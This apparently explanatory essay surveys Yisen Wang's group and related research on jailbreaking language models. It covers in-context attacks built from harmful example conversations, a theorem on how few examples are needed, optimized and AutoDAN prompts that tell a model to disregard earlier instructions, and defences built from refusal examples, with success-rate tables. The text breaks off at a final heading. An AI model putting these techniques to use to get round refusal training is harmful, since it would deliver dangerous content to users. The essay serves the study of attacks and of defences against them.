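# Yisen Wang on the fragility of safety training in language models

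## Yisen Wang's research and the ideas it starts from

Yisen Wang is an assistant professor at Peking University who studies how machine learning systems behave under deliberate attack. His earlier papers dealt with image classifiers, which can give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Since 2023 his group has studied a comparable weakness in large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the right prompt can make them comply anyway. Safety is only part of his work, and Peking University's faculty page *Yisen Wang* lists his areas as self-supervised learning theory, trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2018, according to an older Peking University page (2020). His profile at Peking University's ZERO Lab also lists research visits to Georgia Tech and to the University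 of Melbourne, where his host was James Bailey, later a co-author of several of the image papers.

His group's case about language models rests mainly on four papers. In October 2023 Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, showed that a handful of example conversations in a prompt can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) cites the work as published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, then built a defence prefix, a short optimized string that the developer adds to user prompts so that the model refuses attacks. Yisen Wang is last and corresponding author of both this paper and *Jailbreak and Guard*, and a co-author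 of the other two. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024) is a theory paper on how a model can improve its answers by reading criticism of its earlier attempts, and *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) is about using a model's internal representations to rank its candidate replies for safety.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and demonstrations

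A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, some of it toxic or dangerous. Safety fine-tuning, also called refusal training, is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, often based on human judgements of which reply is better. It lowers the probability of a harmful reply, but Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect that probability to reach exactly zero, given the complexity of language and the toxic material in the training data.

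A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance as role-play. Automated searches find others, called optimized prompts. These searches often use the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output.

The group's first paper relies on a different property of language models, their ability to pick up a task from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a user writes three film reviews, labels each one as favourable or unfavourable, and then adds a fourth without a label, the model will usually supply the missing label in the same style. Formally, the prompt is a sequence $[x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{new}}]$, where each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration, an example request with its reply, and the model continues the pattern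 for $x_{\text{new}}$. The network's weights don't change, so what the model learns lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

Ordinary demonstrations teach one task, whereas those of Wei and colleagues come from many unrelated tasks and share only their level of safety. In an in-context attack, the demonstrations show an assistant complying with harmful requests; in an in-context defence, the developer adds demonstrations of refusal. The self-correction paper extends the idea by replacing examples chosen by people with the model's own earlier attempts. Each demonstration is a triple $(x, y_i, r_i)$ of the user's question, one attempted answer, and a criticism or score of that attempt. The scores need not be accurate, though their quality matters a great deal.

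The usual measure in this field is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. The simplest way to decide which replies count is to search each one for stock phrases of refusal, but this counts a useless reply as a success if it contains none of those phrases. Wei and colleagues therefore combined the phrase search with a language model fine-tuned to judge harmfulness, and had people settle the cases where the two disagreed.

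Success rates also depend on which requests are used. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 together with an influential automated attack, holds about 500 harmful requests. HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2024), also covers requests that come with supporting context and requests for copyrighted text. In the group's tests with no attack, OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 0% of the AdvBench requests and 11% of the HarmBench ones. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, complied with 1% and 19%.

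### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers commonly study the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a small network without any protection against such changes. It recognised 89.39% of the unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones. The attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the classifier's loss (its error score) depends on each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats the process 10 or 20 times.

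Adversarial training, the most successful defence, runs such attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its correct label, $h_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. In words, training looks for weights that keep the average loss low even when every image arrives in its worst permitted version. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, and the 2019 paper is about how well training needs to solve it.

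To measure this, Wang and colleagues defined a quantity for an attacked image $x^k$ that started out as $x^0$:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \big\langle x - x^k,\ \nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x^k), y)\big\rangle$$

It estimates, from the gradient at the current point, how much further a permitted change could raise the loss. A value of zero means the attack has converged. Well-converged attacks improved the final model when they came late in training, but early on they were unnecessary and could do harm. The paper therefore starts with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. On a large network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 48.70%. The convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input around each image. This is a strong assumption, since the paper describes the inner problem as typically non-concave.

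A year later, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) addressed the fact that adversarial training attacks even images the model already gets wrong, although an adversarial example makes sense only for an image it would otherwise get right. Their method puts more weight on keeping the prediction stable under attack when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In tests reported in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), this method reached 58.56% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 56.10% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of four attacks, it did worse than plain adversarial training, with 51.10% against 52.60%. Robustness figures therefore depend on the attack used in the test, and the same caution applies to every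 defence of a language model.

Wu, Xia and Wang were addressing a different problem, the gap in robustness between training and test images. One adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of new ones. Their method perturbs the weights as well as the images. At each step it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss across a whole batch, and trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.60% to 54.04%, and training took about 8% longer. Defences borrowed from image research come from a field that has progressed a few points at a time. Even the most robust model in their comparison, which was trained with extra unlabelled images, failed on about 40% of the attacked images. Wu, Xia and Wang close by warning against overoptimism about AI safety, since "we are still far from complete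 model robustness".

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. Without this access, a black-box attacker must either query the model and learn from its outputs or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. White-box attacks can be much more effective. The small CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained with gradually stronger attacks classified 42.40% of images correctly under a white-box attack and 72.02% under the black-box version.

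Grey-box attacks lie in between, and usage of the term varies. Mo and colleagues use it to mean that key parts of the defence, such as the model's weights and any detection system, are hidden from the attacker. (In their experiments, they also use it to describe the defender's access to the weights of the model to be protected.) They argue that developers of language models should aim for grey-box robustness, and regard white-box robustness as "an ideal goal rather than a practical one". This is reasonable for a company that serves its model over the internet, because it can keep the weights secret, monitor inputs and outputs, and add text to every prompt. It is much less reasonable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without that text. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, in a talk summarised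 in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Image researchers began to insist on testing defences against such attacks after new attacks broke many published defences. Wang and colleagues cite this history to explain why they chose to improve adversarial training, which had held up better than the other defences. The group also used an adaptive attack in its first language-model paper, in which Wei and colleagues tested their in-context defence against optimized prompts. They ran the search for these prompts with the safe demonstrations already in place, so that the attack could adjust to them.

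Full adversarial training did not carry over to language models. In 2023 Wei and colleagues called it "somewhat impractical and ineffective" for these models because of the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the group's early defences work through the prompt and do not change the weights.

### The view in three claims

Wang's most direct public statement about safety training is that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it". He summed up his group's finding this way in a short talk at the San Diego workshop, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025). Post-training here means additional training for a speciality such as mathematical reasoning or medicine. Wang is last and corresponding author of the paper behind the talk, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026). Its main case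 is two small reasoning models, made by training general-purpose models on long worked solutions in the style of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Without a jailbreak, both gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A few demonstrations of refusal in the prompt cut this to 1%. On JailbreakBench, another such set, the improvement was smaller, from 33% to 17% for one model and from 45% to 23% for the other, and each lost 11 percentage points on a test of school mathematics.

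Li and colleagues then removed the parts of each network that mattered most for reasoning, sparing those that also mattered for safe replies. Harmful replies became clearly rarer, whereas removing 20% of the network at random made no difference. They conclude that the reasoning ability suppresses a safety mechanism that is still there. The evidence is good, but the AdvBench result is a little circular because they used that set both to choose which parts to spare and to measure the result. JailbreakBench is the fairer test. The damage comes from a change to the weights, without an attacker, so it shows that safety fine-tuning is easy to disturb but not what a hostile prompt can do.

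Neither the talk nor this paper sets out a general position on how to make language models safe. The view that connects the group's work is a reading of its papers, and it comes down to three claims:

1. A prompt alone can override refusal training. Wei and colleagues say this almost in so many words, and support it with a theorem about demonstrations and with experiments, among them an 81% success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench.
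2. This weakness resembles that of image classifiers. Mo and colleagues draw the comparison in their introduction and model their defence on adversarial training.
3. Developers should therefore design alignment to withstand attackers, and test it against them. This is an inference from the group's practice of building defences against attacks and trying adaptive ones, and the preference of Mo and colleagues for grey-box robustness limits how strong an attacker it has to cover.

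## Theory: why a few examples in a prompt can undo refusal training

Wei and colleagues explain the power of demonstrations with a simple probability model. They write the language model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

where $P_H$ produces harmful replies, $P_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the harmful component before the model has read any prompt. Safety fine-tuning shrinks $\lambda$. The mixture applies to whole conversations, as if the model drew one of the two components at the start and kept to it. Earlier replies are therefore evidence about which component is at work. If an assistant has already complied with five harmful requests, the conversation probably comes from $P_H$, and the model's prediction for the sixth reply shifts accordingly.

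### The assumptions and the proof

Three assumptions turn this idea into a theorem.

1. Requests reveal nothing about the component, so $P_H(x) = P_S(x)$. Only the replies differ.
2. Each component ignores the earlier conversation: $P_H(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x) = P_H(y \mid x)$, and likewise for $P_S$.
3. The components differ by a margin $\Delta > 0$. For a harmful demonstration, $\ln P_H(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln P_S(y_i \mid x_i) \ge \Delta$. For a safe one, the same holds with $H$ and $S$ exchanged.

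Let $\lambda_k$ be the weight of the harmful component after $k$ harmful demonstrations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_H(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_S(y_i \mid x_i)} \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{k\Delta}$$

The requests cancel under the first assumption, and the second gives each demonstration its own factor. The third makes each factor at least $e^{\Delta}$, so every harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of the harmful component by at least $e^{\Delta}$.

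The model answers the new request from $\lambda_k P_H + (1-\lambda_k) P_S$. Summed over all possible replies, the gap between this distribution and $P_H$ is at most $2(1-\lambda_k)$, which the inequality above keeps below $(2/\lambda)\,e^{-k\Delta}$. The gap is therefore no larger than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ once

$$k \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

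The proof for safe demonstrations is the same with the components exchanged, and the bound then contains $1-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$.

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 8 examples if safety training has cut the harmful weight to 1%, and 13 if it has cut the weight to 0.01%. A hundredfold reduction in $\lambda$ raises the bound by only about five examples because the bound depends on the logarithm of $\lambda$. The shift is also abrupt. If each example adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, a harmful share of 1% grows to about 36% after four examples and 97% after eight.

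In the safe direction, the bound is only 4 demonstrations for the first model and 3 for the second. Even these numbers are higher than necessary, since a model with a harmful weight of 1% is already within 0.02 of $P_S$ with no demonstrations in its prompt. The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but fewer may be enough.

### Where the argument could fail

Wei and colleagues never measure $\lambda$ or $\Delta$, so the theorem doesn't predict how many examples a real model will withstand. Their measured success rates rise with the number of demonstrations, which is consistent with the theorem but also with many other explanations.

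The second assumption is the hardest to accept. Earlier examples can affect a model's replies in many ways, but the proof represents all of this influence with a single weight. It also treats ten near-copies of one demonstration as ten independent pieces of evidence. In a real model, the repeats might have less effect, or part of the prompt might have none.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that ignores the prompt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing something harmful in each sentence, regardless of what came before. No number of demonstrations would raise that chance. Such a model can't be split into one component that stays harmful and another that stays safe. The theorem therefore requires both a nonzero chance of a harmful reply and harmfulness that persists through a conversation, so that past replies help predict the next one.

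Setting $\lambda$ to exactly zero would also stop the attack, though Wei and colleagues think this is unrealistic. Changing $\Delta$ is more promising. The proof assumes that safety training changes only $\lambda$, but training could also alter how much weight a model gives to examples of compliance. In the worked case, halving $\Delta$ raises the bound from 8 demonstrations to 16, a larger increase than the hundredfold cut in $\lambda$ achieved. If the theory is roughly right, developers would gain more by making refusals less dependent on context than by making harmful replies even rarer in ordinary use.

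### Two related impossibility results

The argument has a close ancestor. In April 2023, six months before the in-context attack paper, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that an alignment method which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to hostile prompts. The conference version by Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) scores each sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and splits the model into a badly behaved component with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one. If the two differ by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average, a prompt of

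$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's expected score to within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's level, or below it. This is almost the same formula, with sentences in place of demonstrations. The assumptions are somewhat weaker, because the components may respond to context as long as they remain distinguishable and the bad one stays bad after every prompt.

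Wolf and colleagues also tried to estimate these quantities. Nobody can extract the true components from a language model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in. For two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. The initial weight of the bad component is then at most about one in 66 million. For disagreeableness, the fitted values still implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the model disagreeable, and the length needed in practice was similar. These are rough estimates from a proxy, and neither behaviour involves complying with a dangerous request, but they show how a short attack can work even when the bad component starts with a very small weight.

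The same experiments gave a $\beta$ about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for its pretrained version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may therefore make bad behaviour rarer, which improves $\alpha$, but easier to trigger with a prompt, which worsens $\beta$.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the query. For a harmful concept, the model spreads its probability over $n$ possible replies, some harmful and some safe. A jailbreak is a query that lifts the total probability of the harmful ones above a small threshold. Su and colleagues assume that alignment makes harmful replies less likely without eliminating them, and that the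 attacker can shift the distribution by a distance $\epsilon$. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and the number of harmful replies. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training has packed models into the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread.

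Their theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is stronger than the formula. If $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is 0.99, a $\gamma_s$ of 50 guarantees the attacker a 50% chance, but a $\gamma_s$ of 100 gives no guarantee. A density ratio of 100 is not large when there are thousands of possible replies, and safety training is meant to produce such a concentration. The result also takes the attacker's reach as given, whereas the mixture model accounts for where it comes from. Su and colleagues leave in-context demonstrations to future work.

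Su and colleagues used their analysis to change how models are trained on human preferences. This training usually penalises a model for drifting from a reference model, which helps to keep harmful replies available. When a request is harmful, they add a safety reminder to it before computing the reference model's reply. Across direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench and from 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench. The gain was modest, and the score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

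### How the same channel restores refusals

In the mixture model, a refusal in the prompt is evidence for the safe component in the same way that compliance is evidence for the harmful one. If a prompt holds $k$ harmful and $m$ safe demonstrations, and each shifts the log-odds by exactly $\Delta$, the log-odds of the harmful component are

$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + (k-m)\,\Delta$$

Safe and harmful examples in a prompt cancel one for one. A defender can restore refusals through the prompt because the model infers its behaviour from the conversation, whoever wrote it. But the attacker can cancel the defender's examples the same way, and usually writes last. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed aligning text at the start of the prompt. The length of hostile prompt that guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of that text, but is always finite.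 In their experiment, an aligning prompt delayed the model's turn to bad behaviour by about one sentence. Picking the best-behaved of $n$ sampled replies helps even less, since it adds only $\log n$ to the bracket in their formula.

Backdoor attacks, where an attacker plants demonstrations with a hidden trigger, involve a related balance. In *ICLShield*, Ren derives a bound on the danger that depends mainly on how strongly the model prefers the attacker's pattern over the intended task. The proposed defence shifts that preference towards clean demonstrations.

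The model's own replies also affect its later behavior. Wolf and colleagues show that an attacker who works through a conversation may need more text than one who uses a single prompt, because the model's early refusals strengthen the safe component. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* builds on a similar possibility, that a model's criticism of its own answers can help it correct them.

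### Self-correction as gradient descent

Real language is too complicated for a proof, so the self-correction paper studies a regression problem. The question is a unit vector $x$, and the correct answer is $W^*x$ for an unknown matrix $W^*$. Each attempt $y_i$ in the context has a reward $r_i$, which should be higher the closer the attempt is to the correct answer. The context never includes the correct answer, so the model has to learn by comparing attempts.

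Suppose there are two attempts and $y_1$ has the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard basis for training on preferences, gives this ranking the probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2} + e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}$$

where $W$ is the current estimate of $W^*$. Training would adjust $W$ to make the ranking more probable. A single gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the prediction $Wx$ by

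$$2\eta\,(y_1 - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2) = 2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1 - y_2)$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights that sum to 1 (a different quantity from Wolf's $\beta$). The prediction moves in the direction that leads from the worse attempt to the better one.

The paper proves that one layer of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can perform an equivalent step without changing its weights. One attention head picks the attempt with the highest reward, and a second computes the weighted average of both. For $N$ attempts, the construction needs $N-1$ blocks with three heads each. Each block processes the best remaining attempt and then masks it so the next block can find the next best. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* similarly describes the in-context attack as implicit fine-tuning.

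The formula also shows why the critic matters so much. If the critic gives the worse attempt the higher reward, the same step moves the prediction towards that attempt.

This existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them. The paper tests the construction with small transformers trained on the regression task itself. Models with five layers did much worse than those with twenty, with little gain after fifteen. Models with one attention head did poorly, while using more than three brought no clear benefit, which fits the proof well. Replacing rewards with random numbers sharply increased the error. Because these networks were trained directly on the task, the match is weaker evidence about language models trained on text.

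Experiments on social bias are closer to ordinary use. On multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes, self-correction helped Vicuna-7B most in the categories where its assessments of its own answers were most accurate. Up to three rounds helped when the researchers supplied correct criticism, but performance got worse after about one round with the model's own criticism.

### The jailbreak experiment

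Harmfulness suits self-correction because models recognise it easily. In the jailbreak tests, models judged their own replies correctly close to 100% of the time. The method, Checking-as-Context, has the model answer a request, judge whether its answer was harmful, and answer again. The user sees only the last answer.

The researchers tested three variants, using three rounds of checking by default. The first repeats the user's request after each check. The second places stored, already checked conversations about other harmful requests before the new one. The third asks the model to refine its earlier answer without repeating the request. The tests used 100 AdvBench requests and two attacks: Zou and colleagues' gradient-based search, in individual and transfer versions, and AutoDAN, which generates readable instructions. For comparison, the researchers included a written safety reminder,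 the group's in-context defence, and RAIN, which lets a model evaluate and rewind its output as it writes. The RAIN figures come from the RAIN paper.

| Model and defence | Gradient search, individual | Gradient search, transfer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, no defence | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Safety reminder | 94% | 59% | 88% |
| RAIN | 72% | 55% | not reported |
| In-context defence | 4% | 17% | 86% |
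| Checking, request repeated | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Checking, stored conversations | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Checking, answer refined | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, no defence | 38% | 41% | 12% |
| Safety reminder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In-context defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checking, request repeated | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checking, stored conversations | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Checking, answer refined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

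The drop from 95% to 2% on Vicuna is large, but the in-context defence had reached 4% without self-criticism. On Llama 2, a plain reminder stopped every attack, so those results don't show which method works better. The methods do differ in running time. On Vicuna, three rounds with the request repeated took 7.73 times as long as an undefended reply, compared with 1.30 times for stored conversations. However, the stored conversations used requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the test. None of the attacks was designed with the checking step in mind.

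AutoDAN prompts can tell the model to disregard everything that came before, and repeating the request repeats that instruction. The paper attributes AutoDAN's 88% success rate to this repetition. Refining the earlier answer instead of repeating the request cuts the rate to 29%. In the mixture model, earlier refusals would have kept their full weight as evidence, but here a single instruction seems to have cancelled most of that weight.

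## Experiments with example conversations placed in the prompt

Wei and colleagues ran the in-context attack on three small open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, and on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. All four are now several generations old, so the scores reflect how well safety training held up in 2023 and 2024. The researchers took the test requests from AdvBench and counted successes using the mix of phrase search, judging model and human review described earlier.

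| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | 79% |
| 20 | – | 81% |

With ten demonstrations in the prompt, the attack succeeded for 58% of the requests on Llama-2-7B. One demonstration had very little effect on either model in the table. GPT-4 still refused almost everything after five demonstrations, but most of its refusals disappeared between five and fifteen. The attacker needed only a prompt long enough to hold the examples, without access to the weights or an automated search.

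Under the mixture theorem, every harmful demonstration adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds of the harmful component. Measured in log-odds, Vicuna's success rate rises by about 0.56 per example between one and five demonstrations, by 0.42 between five and ten, and by 0.04 after that. GPT-4's rises by 0.89 per example between five and ten, then by 0.30, then by 0.03. The early increases fit the theory reasonably well, but the levelling-off needs a further explanation. Perhaps some requests are much harder than others, or the harmful component itself produces replies that the judges reject. There may also be a limit to how much demonstrations can change a model's behavior.

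Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found evidence for a limit of this kind. The attack worked without changes on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, another small open model, but failed on Llama models. Harmful examples made a harmful reply from the Llama models more likely, but the probability plateaued, and the models remained safe even with a very large number of examples.

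In the 2026 journal version, Wei, Wang and Li keep the attack, the defence and the theoretical argument, and report tests on multiple models, datasets and competing attacks. They recommend the attack for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the defence for real deployments.

### Refusals as a defence

Wei and colleagues cut the success rate of transferred optimized prompts on Vicuna from 60% to 4% by putting two refusals ahead of the user's message. The success rate of the adaptive attack fell only from 95% to 75%. The self-correction paper reported a much larger drop, from 95% to 4%, probably because its search didn't take the refusals into account. Two examples in a prompt therefore defend well only against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

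The defence was also only partly effective against the group's own attack. With ten harmful demonstrations in the prompt, adding two refusals lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 87% to 56%. If safe and harmful examples cancelled one for one, as in the simplest form of the mixture model, the rate should have been close to that for eight harmful demonstrations, which is roughly 74% when interpolated from the measured points. The actual 56% corresponds to about six, so each refusal offset around two harmful examples, though this is a rough estimate from very few data points.

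### Two conflicts with the group's later paper

Mo and colleagues compared their defence prefix with both methods, and some of their figures look incompatible with the first paper's. They reported that the in-context attack succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna, 10% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2. The first paper had found rates of 87%, 46% and 58% respectively with ten demonstrations.

Most of this gap comes from the number of examples. Mo and colleagues used five, and at five the first paper had 45% for Vicuna and 1% for GPT-4, so the later results are in fact somewhat higher. The way of judging may account for the rest. For this attack they relied on phrase search alone, which tends to overcount successes. (It can also miss some, because their list includes openings such as "It seems" that might well appear in a harmful reply.)

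The Llama-2 figures are harder to reconcile with those of Xhonneux and colleagues, who could not break Llama models with far more examples. A jump from 0% at five demonstrations to 58% at ten is possible, since GPT-4 went from 1% to 46% over the same range. But the 58% is the least well established of the main results until somebody repeats the experiment with the same model version and prompts.

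With only five examples, the in-context attack was also far from the strongest available. On undefended GPT-4, Mo and colleagues measured success rates of 34% for PAIR and 20% for TAP, two attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The in-context attack succeeded 10% of the time, and two kinds of optimized prompt transferred from Vicuna succeeded 7% and 5% of the time. The lead of PAIR and TAP is probably larger than these figures suggest, because their successes counted only if a judging model gave them the top score. On Vicuna, the in-context attack was better than gradient-based prompts at passing a filter that blocks improbable strings of text. The filter cut the success rate of the gradient-based search from 92% to 0% but left the in-context attack at 56%, because example conversations read like ordinary text.

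The second conflict is over how the defence affects the quality of a model's answers. MT-Bench grades answers in two-turn conversations on a scale up to 10. Wei and colleagues found that their defence slightly raised GPT-4's score, but Mo and colleagues reported that a single refusal in the prompt lowered it from 9.32 to 6.67 and lowered GPT-3.5's from 8.39 to 5.61. A drop that large would make the defence useless for a commercial assistant.

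The test set-up may be at fault. In the same experiments, a written safety reminder left Vicuna's score almost unchanged, at 6.58 compared with 6.55, but lowered GPT-4's to 6.28. Two different additions to the prompt therefore caused similar damage on OpenAI's models, and neither had much effect on Vicuna. Mo and colleagues offer no explanation. In a later independent test, reported in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten refusals in the prompt of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and its score fell from 9.2 to 9.0. A small drop is more believable than either a gain or a collapse. The low scores matter beyond the in-context defence because Mo and colleagues use them to argue that their own prefix does less harm to ordinary use.

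### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking, the in-context attack with dozens or hundreds of harmful examples. They first recorded the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the end of a harmful request and projected it onto two axes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. With one harmful example before it, the request landed among the harmful ones. With 2, 4 and 8 examples it moved steadily toward the harmless side, and with 16 it lay entirely on that side.

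This striking movement doesn't determine whether the model will comply. In the same paper's test of longer prompts, Qwen2.5-7B still resisted the attack on 78% of HarmBench requests with 32 examples, though 16 had been enough to move the request across.

The proposed explanation is that the examples act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. If $Z(x)$ is the internal representation of the request $x$, and $\ell_i$ is the training loss on the $i$-th of $N$ harmful examples, the claimed shift is

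$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In words, reading the examples moves the representation in the direction that training on them would. The derivation starts by assuming an update of this form and then expands it to first order, so it describes the consequences of implicit fine-tuning more than it proves that fine-tuning occurs. The formula also has trouble with the fact it is meant to explain. Because it divides by $N$, sixteen identical examples would move the representation no further than one, unless the step size grows with the length of the prompt.

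In the defence that comes out of this work, the developer adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after everything the user has written. Wei and colleagues had suggested putting refusals after the conversation but did not test it. Chen and colleagues tested three positions for the example on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
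| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal in the right place lowered the HarmBench rate far more than ten ordinary refusals in the style of the in-context defence, which left it at 55.0%. If only the number of examples mattered, one refusal would have the same negligible effect in all three positions, since it should cancel only a few of the harmful examples. The mixture theorem's second assumption, that earlier conversation matters only through a single running weight, looks wrong in a way that helps the defender.

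It is less clear why the last position works so well. Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal produces a concentrated counter-update that pulls the request's representation back. But in models of this type each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so text placed after the request cannot change how the model represented it. The refusal has to act on the reply directly. A simpler explanation is that these models give extra weight to whatever they read last. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) supports this with experiments on four models. The order of demonstrations mattered, and the study found a strong bias towards the most recent ones.

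Reading a refusal in the prompt did not make Llama-3.1-8B refuse everything that followed. Its rate of refusing harmless questions on XSTest, a set of innocent requests that sound dangerous, went from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics went from 78.1 to 77.8. The paper gives the attack's undefended rate of 63.5% as the result for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the defended rate stayed at or below 4.2% from 32 to 256 examples. A more serious gap is that the main experiments include no attacker who knows about the added refusal and writes a prompt to neutralise it. This matters because the in-context defence also looked excellent until Wei and colleagues tested it against such an attacker.

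### When refusals make a model less safe

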